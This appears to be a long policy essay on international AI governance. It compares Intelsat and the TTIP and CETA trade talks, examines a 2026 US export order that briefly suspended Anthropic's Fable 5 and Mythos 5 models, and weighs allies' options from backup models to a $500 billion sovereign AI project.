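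Public attention explains only some of this. Europeans worried about a "technology gap" with the United States, and Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber's 1967 book *Le défi américain* ("The American Challenge") made the worry famous. This and President de Gaulle's hostility to American dominance helped make a rocket politically attractive in France. But the United States hardened its terms because Comsat and the aerospace industry lobbied for it. A White House official, Clay Whitehead, complained that the Shuttle deal would give away American know-how "at 10 cents on the dollar". The government also worried that help with rockets would also help with nuclear missiles. A small group with a lot to lose can narrow the range of possible agreements without any public debate, which counts against the claim that officials bargain flexibly until voters start paying attention.

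### The proposal for an Intelsat for AI

Forethought, a research organisation, proposed in March 2025 that governments consider Intelsat as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive work. It argues that Intelsat shows how an international project could work, not that such a project is necessarily a good idea. Under this model, the United States would start with most of the votes, its allies would have a say in important decisions, and a small group of founders would sign interim terms quickly and leave the harder questions for later. Intelsat's own interim terms were signed two years after the American law.

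Leicht replied the same month that American foreign policy has changed. In the 1960s the United States wanted to lead the free world and made some sacrifices to do so. He argues that it now refuses to make even fairly minor concessions to allies in return for modest contributions. It would be harder today to win American political support for the World Trade Organization, NATO or Intelsat itself. He expects the United States to bargain with one country at a time.

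Leicht is probably right about the direction, but the United States was never very generous in Intelsat. It took 61% of the votes when it had an overwhelming lead, and it tightened the launch terms as soon as its industry complained. The allies' gains in 1973 came partly from a promise the United States had made when it was in a hurry. The United States still wants to reach undecided countries before a rival does, but it can now do that by selling them AI systems, without offering anyone a vote.

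Intelsat is a poor guide to AI in other ways too. Countries could tolerate the eight and a half years between its interim and permanent agreements because a satellite system takes years to build and a country that waited could still join a useful one. ChatGPT appeared only four years ago, and an ally that accepted weak interim terms for AI might find that the important decisions had been made before the renegotiation began. Forethought also points out that the United States might not trade later influence for early control if it expects its lead to grow.

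Ownership also differs. Congress created Comsat for this purpose, and the US government controlled all American launchers. Private companies own the frontier models and most of the chips, so Washington would have to buy a share or compel the companies to provide one before it could offer any to Japan or Germany. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that it would be more practical for AI companies to have shareholders from many countries. Foreign shareholding would spread the profits, but Intelsat's members also owned shares and still objected that an American company ran the system and American factories got the work.

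Military value is the hardest difference to overcome. Armed forces built their own classified satellite networks, which made it easier to share the civilian one, but the same frontier model can summarise patient records and find weaknesses in an enemy's software. Forethought suggests that a few founding members could have full access and later members less, but the later members would then be in much the same position as Symphonie's owners. Forethought also notes that one difference favours allies, because the United States needs Dutch and Taiwanese companies to make AI chips but did not need allies' technology to build satellites.

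A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat and says that most of the benefit depends on the project having a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in practice. Allies would find that condition hard to accept. Intelsat's members first committed to one global system, but within a decade the Europeans had insisted on the right to build their own.

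### The transatlantic trade talks

The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, or TTIP, is a much better test of public attention. Negotiations opened in July 2013. Tariffs between the United States and the EU were already low, so most of the expected gains depended on making their rules more compatible.

This was the purpose of "regulatory cooperation". Each side would tell the other early about planned rules, listen to its comments and, where possible, accept its safety tests. Critics feared that American officials and companies would use the procedure to weaken European rules on food and chemicals before any parliament saw them. Their favourite example was chicken washed in chlorine, which the EU does not allow. The European Commission repeatedly promised that food standards would not fall, but voters understood the chicken example much more easily than the procedure.

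The other big issue was investor-state dispute settlement, which lets a foreign company that thinks a government has broken its treaty promises take its claim to a panel of arbitrators instead of the national courts. European countries had put clauses allowing this in well over a thousand treaties, and few people had noticed. Then the Swedish energy company Vattenfall used one to demand billions of euros from Germany for deciding to phase out nuclear power. Trade officials considered the clauses routine, but they now looked like a way for foreign companies to punish elected governments.

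The Commission held a public consultation on the arbitration rules in 2014 and received almost 150,000 replies. About 97% came through campaign groups' websites, which supplied ready-made answers, and nearly four-fifths came from Britain, Austria and Germany. The consultation is therefore weak evidence of what the average European thought, but it shows that organised opponents could mobilise many people in a few countries.

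The European Citizens' Initiative is the EU's official procedure for petitions with at least a million signatures. In September 2014 the Commission refused to register one against TTIP and the EU's trade agreement with Canada. The organisers collected signatures anyway and had more than 3.2 million by October 2015. In 2017 an EU court ruled that the refusal had been unlawful.

All this changed the EU's negotiating position. In July 2015 the European Parliament voted 436 to 241 for a resolution calling for a new system to replace investor arbitration. Two months later the Commission proposed a permanent investment court, with judges chosen by governments and a right of appeal. By then the EU could no longer have ratified an agreement that contained the old arbitration clause, and American negotiators never accepted the proposed court.

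But arbitration was only one of many disagreements. The United States did not want to open more state and local government contracts to European companies or to include financial regulation. The EU wanted to reserve names such as "feta" for its own producers, and American farmers wanted to sell more food in Europe. In August 2016 Germany's economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said that the talks had in effect failed, and complained that negotiators had not finished any of the 27 chapters in 14 rounds. France asked to end the talks. Britain, a strong supporter of the agreement, had just voted to leave the EU. Negotiators held one more round in October, but the talks stopped after Americans elected Donald Trump. In 2019 the EU's governments declared their negotiating instructions obsolete.

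Public attention led the Commission to give up the old arbitration clause and left French and German ministers with little reason to save the talks. But the dispute over government contracts would have been difficult even if nobody had heard of TTIP. Public anger about trade contributed to Trump's victory, but that anger was mostly about China, Mexico and a planned Pacific agreement.

### Why the agreement with Canada survived

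The EU and Canada signed their trade agreement, CETA, on 30 October 2016, as the TTIP talks were failing. CETA had faced much of the same opposition, and the petition had named both agreements. CETA's original text, finished in 2014, also contained investor arbitration.

In February 2016 Canada and the EU agreed to replace CETA's arbitration panels with a version of the investment court that the United States would not accept. This change helped Gabriel win his party's support for CETA in September, a month after he had dismissed TTIP.

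The agreement then almost failed in Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium. The Belgian government needed the consent of its regions before it could sign, and the parliament of Wallonia, which had about 3.6 million people in an EU of roughly 500 million, refused. To win it over, the EU and Canada added an interpretive text confirming that governments kept their right to regulate and that foreign investors would get no better treatment than domestic ones. Belgium also promised to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the investment court was legal, and the judges ruled in 2019 that it was.

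These concessions required very little of Canada. Like the small research institute in the earlier example, they worked because they were aimed at the people whose votes were missing. They also postponed part of the problem. Most of CETA took effect provisionally in September 2017, but the investment court did not, because every member state had to ratify it first.

CETA is fairly strong evidence against the view that public attention alone kills agreements. The comparison with TTIP is imperfect, since Canada's economy is smaller than that of the United States and Europeans were less afraid of its companies. CETA's negotiators had also finished a text before opposition peaked, so they could concentrate on the clauses people hated, while TTIP's negotiators still disagreed about almost everything.

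We can learn only a limited amount about AI from either trade agreement. When TTIP failed, transatlantic trade continued under the old rules, and Europeans lost only a forecast gain. An ally that fails to agree on AI may lose models that its hospitals and companies already use, so it should be more willing to compromise. AI also changes quickly. The clauses that Wallonia objected to in 2016 were much the same as those the negotiators had written, whereas a clause about frontier models may cover a very different technology after two years of talks.

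The trade negotiators also had more control over what they were offering. Governments can change their own tariffs and regulations, but access to a model depends on a company that can raise the price or withdraw the model. The Commission was able to answer complaints about secrecy in TTIP by publishing its proposals. A government bargaining over models that can break into computer networks would find it much harder to publish the details, even if publication were the best way to calm its voters.

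## Control over deployment and the June 2026 suspension of American models

Either a company or its government can withdraw a model from foreign customers. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had switched both off for every customer worldwide because of a US Commerce Department order. According to the research firm Gartner, cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

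### Eighteen days in June

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use its models to defend computer systems. The Jerusalem Post reported that, before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos, including some in health care, power and water.

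The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which reached the company at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

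Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of the affected customers. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

Officials had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that weaker models on the market could do the same things.

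G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days later. At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed the "trusted partners" plan with Lutnick. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. If an ally such as Germany is the partner, its government can presumably decide which hospitals and ministries get the model, but if the partners are companies, Washington can pick them one by one and the German government may have no say.

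On the last day, the leaders put the idea to the heads of the AI companies (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*). In a joint statement, the leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI (B.T., 2026, *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*). The White House promised only "an open line of communication with our allies".

Lutnick's next letter, on 26 June, did create trusted partners, but they were all American organisations. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for entities listed in an annex, which Anthropic said operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had by then weakened the cyber defences of allies around the world.

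On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity to it, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported. Anthropic published a longer version of its promises:

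- American officials will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and can test the safeguards before release.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious misuse and ways around its safeguards.
- It will provide staff and compute for joint research on AI security.
- It will help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

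All four promises are to the US government. Allies got the models back but received no assurance against another suspension. Lutnick wrote in his letter that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for a reevaluation and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

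No G7 agreement on trusted partners seems to have followed. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. In September it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A foreign electricity company may therefore have access to a Mythos model today, but only as a vetted customer, and its government has no treaty to invoke if that access ends.

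### Why remote access had not counted as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. The department can send one without writing a rule for the whole industry. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June.

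The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods with military uses, let the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

The department had never used either power like this. When a nurse in Lyon asks an American model a question, her text travels to a data centre, perhaps in Virginia, and the answer comes back. The model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy, stay in the data centre. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's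 website in June.

Mayer Brown also considered it new for the department to treat the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The Biden administration's diffusion framework had covered weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. A worldwide ban on foreigners was also an odd use of a regulation about military intelligence in a few named countries.

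Congress seems to have shared some of these doubts. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) lists 12 questions that four House members from both parties sent Lutnick on 18 June. The members asked whether the department had followed the public notice process in the 2018 law, and whether unrestricted models had the same capabilities.

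Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. Legion dropped the case once it regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on whether the order was legal.

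The department can therefore send the same kind of letter again, and another customer can sue. An ally can expect little help from the courts, because a lawsuit takes longer than 18 days unless a judge grants an emergency order. If the government lost, Congress could pass the bill and give it the power it lacked.

### How allied leaders reacted

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney gave the most direct answer. On his way to the G7 he told reporters that the suspension showed a need to "build out and diversify", and in a speech in Dublin he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to the Associated Press's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). His answer combines two of the three demands, because building out is a step towards autarky, while a country can diversify and still buy everything from abroad.

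President Macron, the summit's host, had campaigned for digital sovereignty long before June. His government had already begun requiring civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video system. The suspension gave him a better argument for an existing policy, so it would be hard to show that the suspension changed French policy.

The European Commission was conciliatory, although it had presented a package on technology sovereignty earlier in the month. At Évian its president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked for access to American models, saying that the United States and the EU had to be strong partners in AI and that both had an interest in people and companies being able to use the best models safely.

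Members of the European Parliament were angrier. Sobhan reported that some called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch". According to Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, wrote that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires", but still wanted a strategy of cooperation.

These reactions roughly fit Putnam's two-level game. Leaders who had to deal with Washington that week asked for access, while legislators, whose votes a government may need later, talked about control. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, described the mood as general anxiety about relying on other countries and a desire to do something about it, "whatever that is". Many different measures might satisfy voters who feel that way, so a government has room to choose. The reactions are weak evidence that the suspension narrowed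 the range of agreements governments can sign, since no ally is known to have abandoned a deal over it.

### American security or American politics

Leicht thinks the allies were collateral damage of American domestic policy. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and in March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank, sees a pattern in which the administration adds pressure each time Anthropic refuses a request. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* considers it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls to do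 it.

The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards (Fortune, 2026) and that foreign armed forces or intelligence agencies might then misuse the models. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, the director of the CIA compared the most capable models to nuclear weapons. Anthropic itself had described the first Mythos model as too dangerous to release broadly. A government that believed the models were this dangerous had reason to act quickly when it heard that the safeguards on a public version might fail. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that public evidence supports the department's finding of a risk.

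Other experts thought the risk was overstated, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter about the order. Anthropic found in its tests that several older models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the results that had alarmed officials. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government's testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

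Anthropic's quarrel with the administration can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request that month. But the security case does not explain why the order treated Britain like China. Lutnick could have restricted access only for the countries the regulation names. The 26 June exemption is also hard to explain as a judgement about allies. It covered foreign employees of the approved American organisations, so a Canadian engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but a power company in Canada could not.

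Both motives were probably at work, and either way nobody in Washington seems to have thought much about allies. Which motive was stronger still matters to an ally. If the United States is worried about leaks, an ally can offer better security at its data centres and hope for an exemption, but it has nothing to offer if the real dispute is between the White House and a company in San Francisco.

### What control over deployment requires

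Consider a hospital in an allied country that uses an American model to summarise patient records. For the service to work each morning:

1. The hospital's software must be able to send requests to the model.
2. The developer must keep the hospital's account open.
3. A data centre must have enough free chips to answer.
4. Whoever operates the data centre must be willing and legally able to run the model.

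The hospital's government controls this deployment if foreigners can't break any of these links, or if it has a substitute ready for each link they can break. Few countries can meet the first condition for a frontier model, so most of the practical work goes into substitutes.

Which substitutes are worth paying for depends on which risk a country fears. Leicht's essay *Import Imperatives*, written before the suspension, describes three levels of risk for a country that imports AI. The exporter may raise prices or offer a worse product, as an ordinary software company might. It may restrict supply, as OPEC does with oil. Or it may cut the country off altogether, as Russia did with gas. Leicht wants governments to decide which of these they are insuring against, because a remedy for high prices will do little in a cut-off, and building an independent AI industry just to get lower prices would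 cost far more than it saved.

| Risk | Remedy | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices or a worse product | Several suppliers and software that can switch between them | All the best suppliers may answer to the same government |
| Restricted supply | Data centres at home and in several other countries | Chips come from abroad, and the models may too |
| Complete cut-off | Contracts with notice and compensation | The developer must obey its government first |
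| Complete cut-off | Models in secure local data centres | American rules and owners, and a copy that ages |
| Complete cut-off | A weaker fallback model | The gap between the fallback and the frontier |

### Higher prices and restricted supply

Customers experienced the mildest risk when Fable 5 came back. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked more harmless requests during routine programming and passed them to an older model. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for only part of their weekly allowance, and only for a limited period, before they had to pay extra. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained the model had got worse, including on basic biology questions. An ally that had bought access to Fable 5 would have received a somewhat different product in July from the one it tried in June.

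The usual answer is competition between developers. Leicht recommends that governments avoid data-centre deals that tie them to one developer, and that they own the "scaffolding", the software between a model and the people who use it. A hospital with good scaffolding can switch models without rebuilding its records system. It would still have to test the new model on the hospital's own work, since two excellent models can make different mistakes.

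Using several suppliers gives a country less protection if they are all American. A ministry that had split its work between Anthropic and OpenAI in June would have lost Fable 5 and found GPT-5.6 available only to vetted partners. It would have had to use both companies' older models, which was an inconvenience in June but might be worse in a year when new models can do much more than the previous generation.

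Supply could tighten without any government order, because a developer short of chips may prefer to use them for training or for customers at home. Importers can't stockpile AI answers as they do oil, since the answers depend on questions that users haven't asked yet. Leicht adds that an exporter can always blame a technical shortage, which makes a breach of contract hard to prove.

His remedy is to buy inference from many places, such as the Gulf, Norway and local data centres, and to build some capacity at home. Suppose a country needs 100 units of inference a day and gets 40 from domestic data centres and 60 from one foreign provider. If that provider halves its deliveries, the country loses 30 units. If the country had bought 20 from each of three foreign providers and one of them halved its deliveries, it would lose only 10.

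The protection disappears if the same problem hits every provider. A worldwide chip shortage might halve all three deliveries, and the country would again lose 30 units. If all three providers ran American models and Washington ordered American developers to stop serving foreigners, the country would lose all 60. It might also lose the 40 domestic units unless the data centres had another model to run, because having compute at home doesn't give a country the right to run a model.

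### A complete cut-off

Leicht called a cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would badly damage the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. The suspension is a poor test of that prediction because it lasted 18 days, affected Americans as well, and began three days after Fable 5's release, before anyone could have come to depend on the model. But it showed that a government may turn off a model without intending to coerce anyone, so the harm that deliberate coercion would do to the exporter is not enough to protect an ally.

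Better contract terms are the cheapest way for customers to protect themselves. Spencer Fane advises them to ask for prompt notice of any threatened export order, lower fees during a suspension, help moving to another model and the right to end the contract if the suspension lasts long enough. Most contracts lacked such terms in June. They offered credits for short outages and sometimes allowed termination after long ones, but the 18-day suspension fell between the two.

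These terms would have reduced the harm, but they would not have kept the model available. A company that has 90 minutes to obey or face criminal penalties will not honour a promise of 30 days' notice. The hospital may get its money back but will still have no summaries in the morning. Leicht considers the developers' standard terms too volatile to rely on, so he wants government-backed framework agreements with the developers, under which companies can sign their own contracts. Such an agreement might make prices and service steadier, but the developer would still have to obey an order from Washington.

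For the most sensitive uses, he suggests that a country run models in its own high-security data centres, under special contracts with the developers. If the weights are on a server near Stuttgart, nobody in California can disable the model by closing an account. This is the strongest of the technical remedies, but it has several weaknesses.

The first is export law. The June letter required a licence for exports from the United States, re-exports, and transfers within a foreign country. If an American developer sent weights to a German data centre, a later order with the same wording might forbid the operator to pass them to a German ministry. If access counts as a transfer, as the department claimed, the order might even forbid the operator to let the ministry use the weights where they are. Germany could tell the operator to ignore the order, but the operator might then lose its supply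 of American chips and software, and would have to decide whether one model was worth that risk.

The data centre's owner also matters, because an American cloud company must obey American orders wherever its buildings are. Servers in Germany are within reach of German police and courts, but their American owner is still within reach of the Commerce Department. A German company with German staff would be safer. An arrangement like G42's with Microsoft solves the ownership problem, but the operator is still exposed to American orders.

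A local copy also goes out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5. An ally with its own copy of Fable 5 would have had a superseded model by September, and the developer could withhold the update without touching the copy. An older model may be fine for summarising patient records, but it is more dangerous to rely on one to defend a power grid against attackers who use the newest models.

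Developers have their own reasons to refuse. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without permission. Some safeguards also work outside the model. For example, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. If a foreign ministry runs the model in a sealed building, Anthropic cannot see attempts at misuse there or report them to Washington, as it has promised to do. Letting Anthropic monitor the model's use would mean letting an American company read the ministry's queries.

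The last remedy is to accept a worse model. Leicht suggests that European countries could keep a company such as Mistral going as a joint fallback. He also told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive back-up for some applications, since anyone can download them and run them with relatively little risk. No foreign government can recall a copy already on a local server, though Chinese developers may stop publishing their best models.

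How much a fallback model helps depends on the task. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put China about six months behind the American frontier. A tax office could tolerate that lag, but a bank might not be able to if its attackers had the newest model. The fallback also has to work when it is needed. A ministry that has never run its services on Mistral for a week does not know whether it can, and it might discover during an emergency that its records system accepts only Claude.

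The June suspension was less disruptive than it might have been, partly because customers could still use Opus 4.8, Anthropic's older model. But Opus 4.8 was also American, and the same letter could have listed it.

### The clauses that a demand for control rules out

An ally that wants these remedies will object to four kinds of clause that the United States has reason to ask for.

American negotiators will want licences they can revoke at once, because a dangerous flaw may come to light without warning. The ally will want notice, published criteria and a chance to object. An access parity clause does not settle this, because it only protects the ally from being treated worse than American customers. In June 2026, an ally with such a clause could have complained that the order named only foreigners, but equal treatment would have given it no access until 26 June, because Americans had none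 either.

**Nationality checks.** A rule about foreign nationals causes problems even inside the United States, where Legion lost Fable 5 because it had developers in Canada. In an allied country, nearly every user is a foreign national. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, guidance from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. If an agreement exempted only German citizens, a hospital in Berlin would have to stop its Turkish and Syrian doctors from using a tool that their German colleagues could use. A German minister would struggle to defend that in parliament. Approving whole organisations, as Lutnick did on 26 June, avoids this problem but leaves the choice of organisations to officials in Washington.

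**Exclusive suppliers.** The United States might offer better access to a country that agreed to use only American chips, clouds and models. It could argue that mixed systems are harder to secure and that Chinese equipment might leak secrets. The ally would first lose its cheap remedies, because it could no longer use competing suppliers to bargain down prices and might have to give up the fallback model it would need in a cut-off. It would then rely almost entirely on the American promise not to revoke the licence.

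American officials want to know that chips and model weights are still where the buyer said they would be. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The diffusion framework had a similar purpose, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described as keeping American AI tied to US regulatory oversight wherever companies deployed it.

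Many allies could probably accept a location check, because it need not reveal what the chips are doing. They would find it much harder to let inspectors enter a defence ministry's data centre or read its logs, but Washington would learn the most about misuse from those inspections. Inspecting a model also doesn't give an ally control over it. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but British users still lost the model that Friday along with everyone else.

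## Autarky: the demand for AI built at home

Even with notice periods, local copies and fallback models, an ally still uses AI that somebody else designed. Many politicians would rather end this dependence by building AI at home, but they seldom say what that would cost. In September Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said that Europe must build its own AI or risk losing access (Stan, 2026, *Lagarde*).

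### The $500 billion project

Days after the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimated that a coalition of democracies could build a developer to match the American leaders for about $500 billion over four years. His main items add up as follows:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275 to 300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
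| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies and teams | 25 |
| Borrowed and rented compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the programming | 3 |
| Total | 486 to 511 |

Compute accounts for more than half of the cost. Leicht assumes that the project would need about as much compute as one major American developer has already scheduled, because it would serve fewer customers but do more research. That means about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. The cost would be nearly $100,000 per chip, including the building that houses the chips.

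Leicht warns that these figures might be off by a lot and trusts only their order of magnitude. For example, he allows about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the $5 million to $8 million a year he proposes for each, they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. Correcting this would lower the total by only about 1%.

The project would cost $125 billion a year if the spending were spread evenly. The EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely founders, together produce roughly $25 trillion a year, so they would pay about 0.5% of their combined GDP. For comparison, NATO members long promised to spend 2% of GDP on defence.

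Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The project would cost about a sixth of that per year, which is less than Meta alone plans to spend. Leicht thinks such comparisons are misleading because these companies also need compute to serve billions of people, while the project would have few customers at first.

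The money might be harder to spend than to raise, because the chips come from Nvidia and Washington could forbid their export as easily as it restricted the models. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. He hopes that Nvidia, facing the loss of a large customer and some of its supplies, would then lobby Washington for the project. The new developer would also have to rent American coding agents until it had its own, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for building rival ones.

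If all this worked, Leicht would expect a model close to the frontier within months of the first data centres opening, and a frontier model about two years after the launch. Even this plan, the most expensive one for self-supply, starts with an order for 3 million American chips. Making the chips at home too would require another, much longer industrial programme.

Leicht still prefers a division of labour in which American companies build the models while allies get good at using them, supply things that American industry needs and negotiate for access, and he does not recommend starting the project now. He offers it for a world in which frontier models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and no ally can trust the United States to keep supplying the models. He thinks the evidence is moving in that direction. He expects some readers to take the essay as a plan and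 others to take it as proof that nobody will ever carry out the project, and he predicts that governments won't.

### The Oxford blueprint

Seven months earlier, a group of 29 that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had made a more hopeful case in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University's AI governance initiative. They argue that countries without frontier models will be dependent if they adopt American or Chinese systems and weak if they hold back, but that a partnership of "bridge powers" could avoid both outcomes by pooling compute, researchers and data. They offer CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus as partial precedents.

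Their cost projections are much lower than Leicht's. They expect the cost of the most expensive training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the most expensive computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. But these are prices for one run and one cluster, and a leading developer may pay for several of each in a year. Leicht's total also covers failed experiments, the agents that write the code, and salaries, so the two sets of numbers could both be right.

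The argument for pooling is strongest on cost. Training a model costs the same whether five million or five hundred million people use it, so each member's share falls as more countries join. The cost of answering users' requests does not fall in this way, because every new member brings its own users.

However, the other G7 countries start far behind the United States. In October 2025 they had clusters equivalent to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States, according to the Epoch AI data in the blueprint. The EU's five planned "gigafactories", with at least 100,000 chips each, would improve this considerably, but together they would still have only a sixth of the chips that Leicht thinks one developer needs.

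The blueprint's best-known figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Meeting either condition is enough, so a Canadian who has spent ten years at an American company counts, as does a researcher from a country that would never join. The figure shows that many leading researchers could return to a home outside the two AI powers, but it gives little indication of how many would. Leicht budgets for pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars each, plus $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits would forfeit.

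The two plans differ most on what happens if the project falls short. Abecassis and colleagues think the investment would still produce trained people, good datasets and useful infrastructure. They also think a partnership could get near the frontier with less money by betting on new methods. Leicht thinks that bet is unlikely to succeed, because a rich American developer is more likely to find the new methods first. He thinks a project that misses the frontier would become another subsidised second-place company, and that governments should fund it fully or not at all.

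Politicians tend to prefer something in between. *CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes a budget of €35 billion over three years, around a tenth of Leicht's yearly figure. That might pay for excellent research on trustworthy AI, the proposed institution's stated mission, but by Leicht's estimate it would not be enough for independence from American models.

### Would a weaker model be enough?

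A country can avoid this expense if models somewhat behind the frontier meet most of its needs. In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz points out that many tasks in companies and public services don't require the most advanced systems, though he also thinks the EU would lose a lot without access to them.

Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, is more sceptical of the frontier. In July she debated Maximilian Negele, who worked on *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe declines because it has too little compute and loses access to the best models. In the transcript, *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026), Kaltheuner argues that the scenario holds only if larger models keep improving, the leaders stay out of reach, most of the economic value arises at the frontier, and the best models are worth their extra cost.

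Amazon released a downloadable model called Ergo on 1 December. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

Whether Ergo is good enough depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose a task costs $10 with Opus and $1 with Ergo. Opus fails 15 times in 100 and Ergo 35 times, so choosing Ergo saves $900 per 100 tasks but adds 20 failures. Ergo is the better buy if an employee can fix each failure for less than $45. A tax office drafting routine letters could probably do that, but a company that discovers the failure after its network goes down could not.

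European models do worse on this measure than American and Chinese ones. CFG's *The geopolitics of AGI* puts them six to twelve months behind both. A European government that wants a good fallback today will therefore look at Chinese models. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre confirmed in October that they were already testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*.

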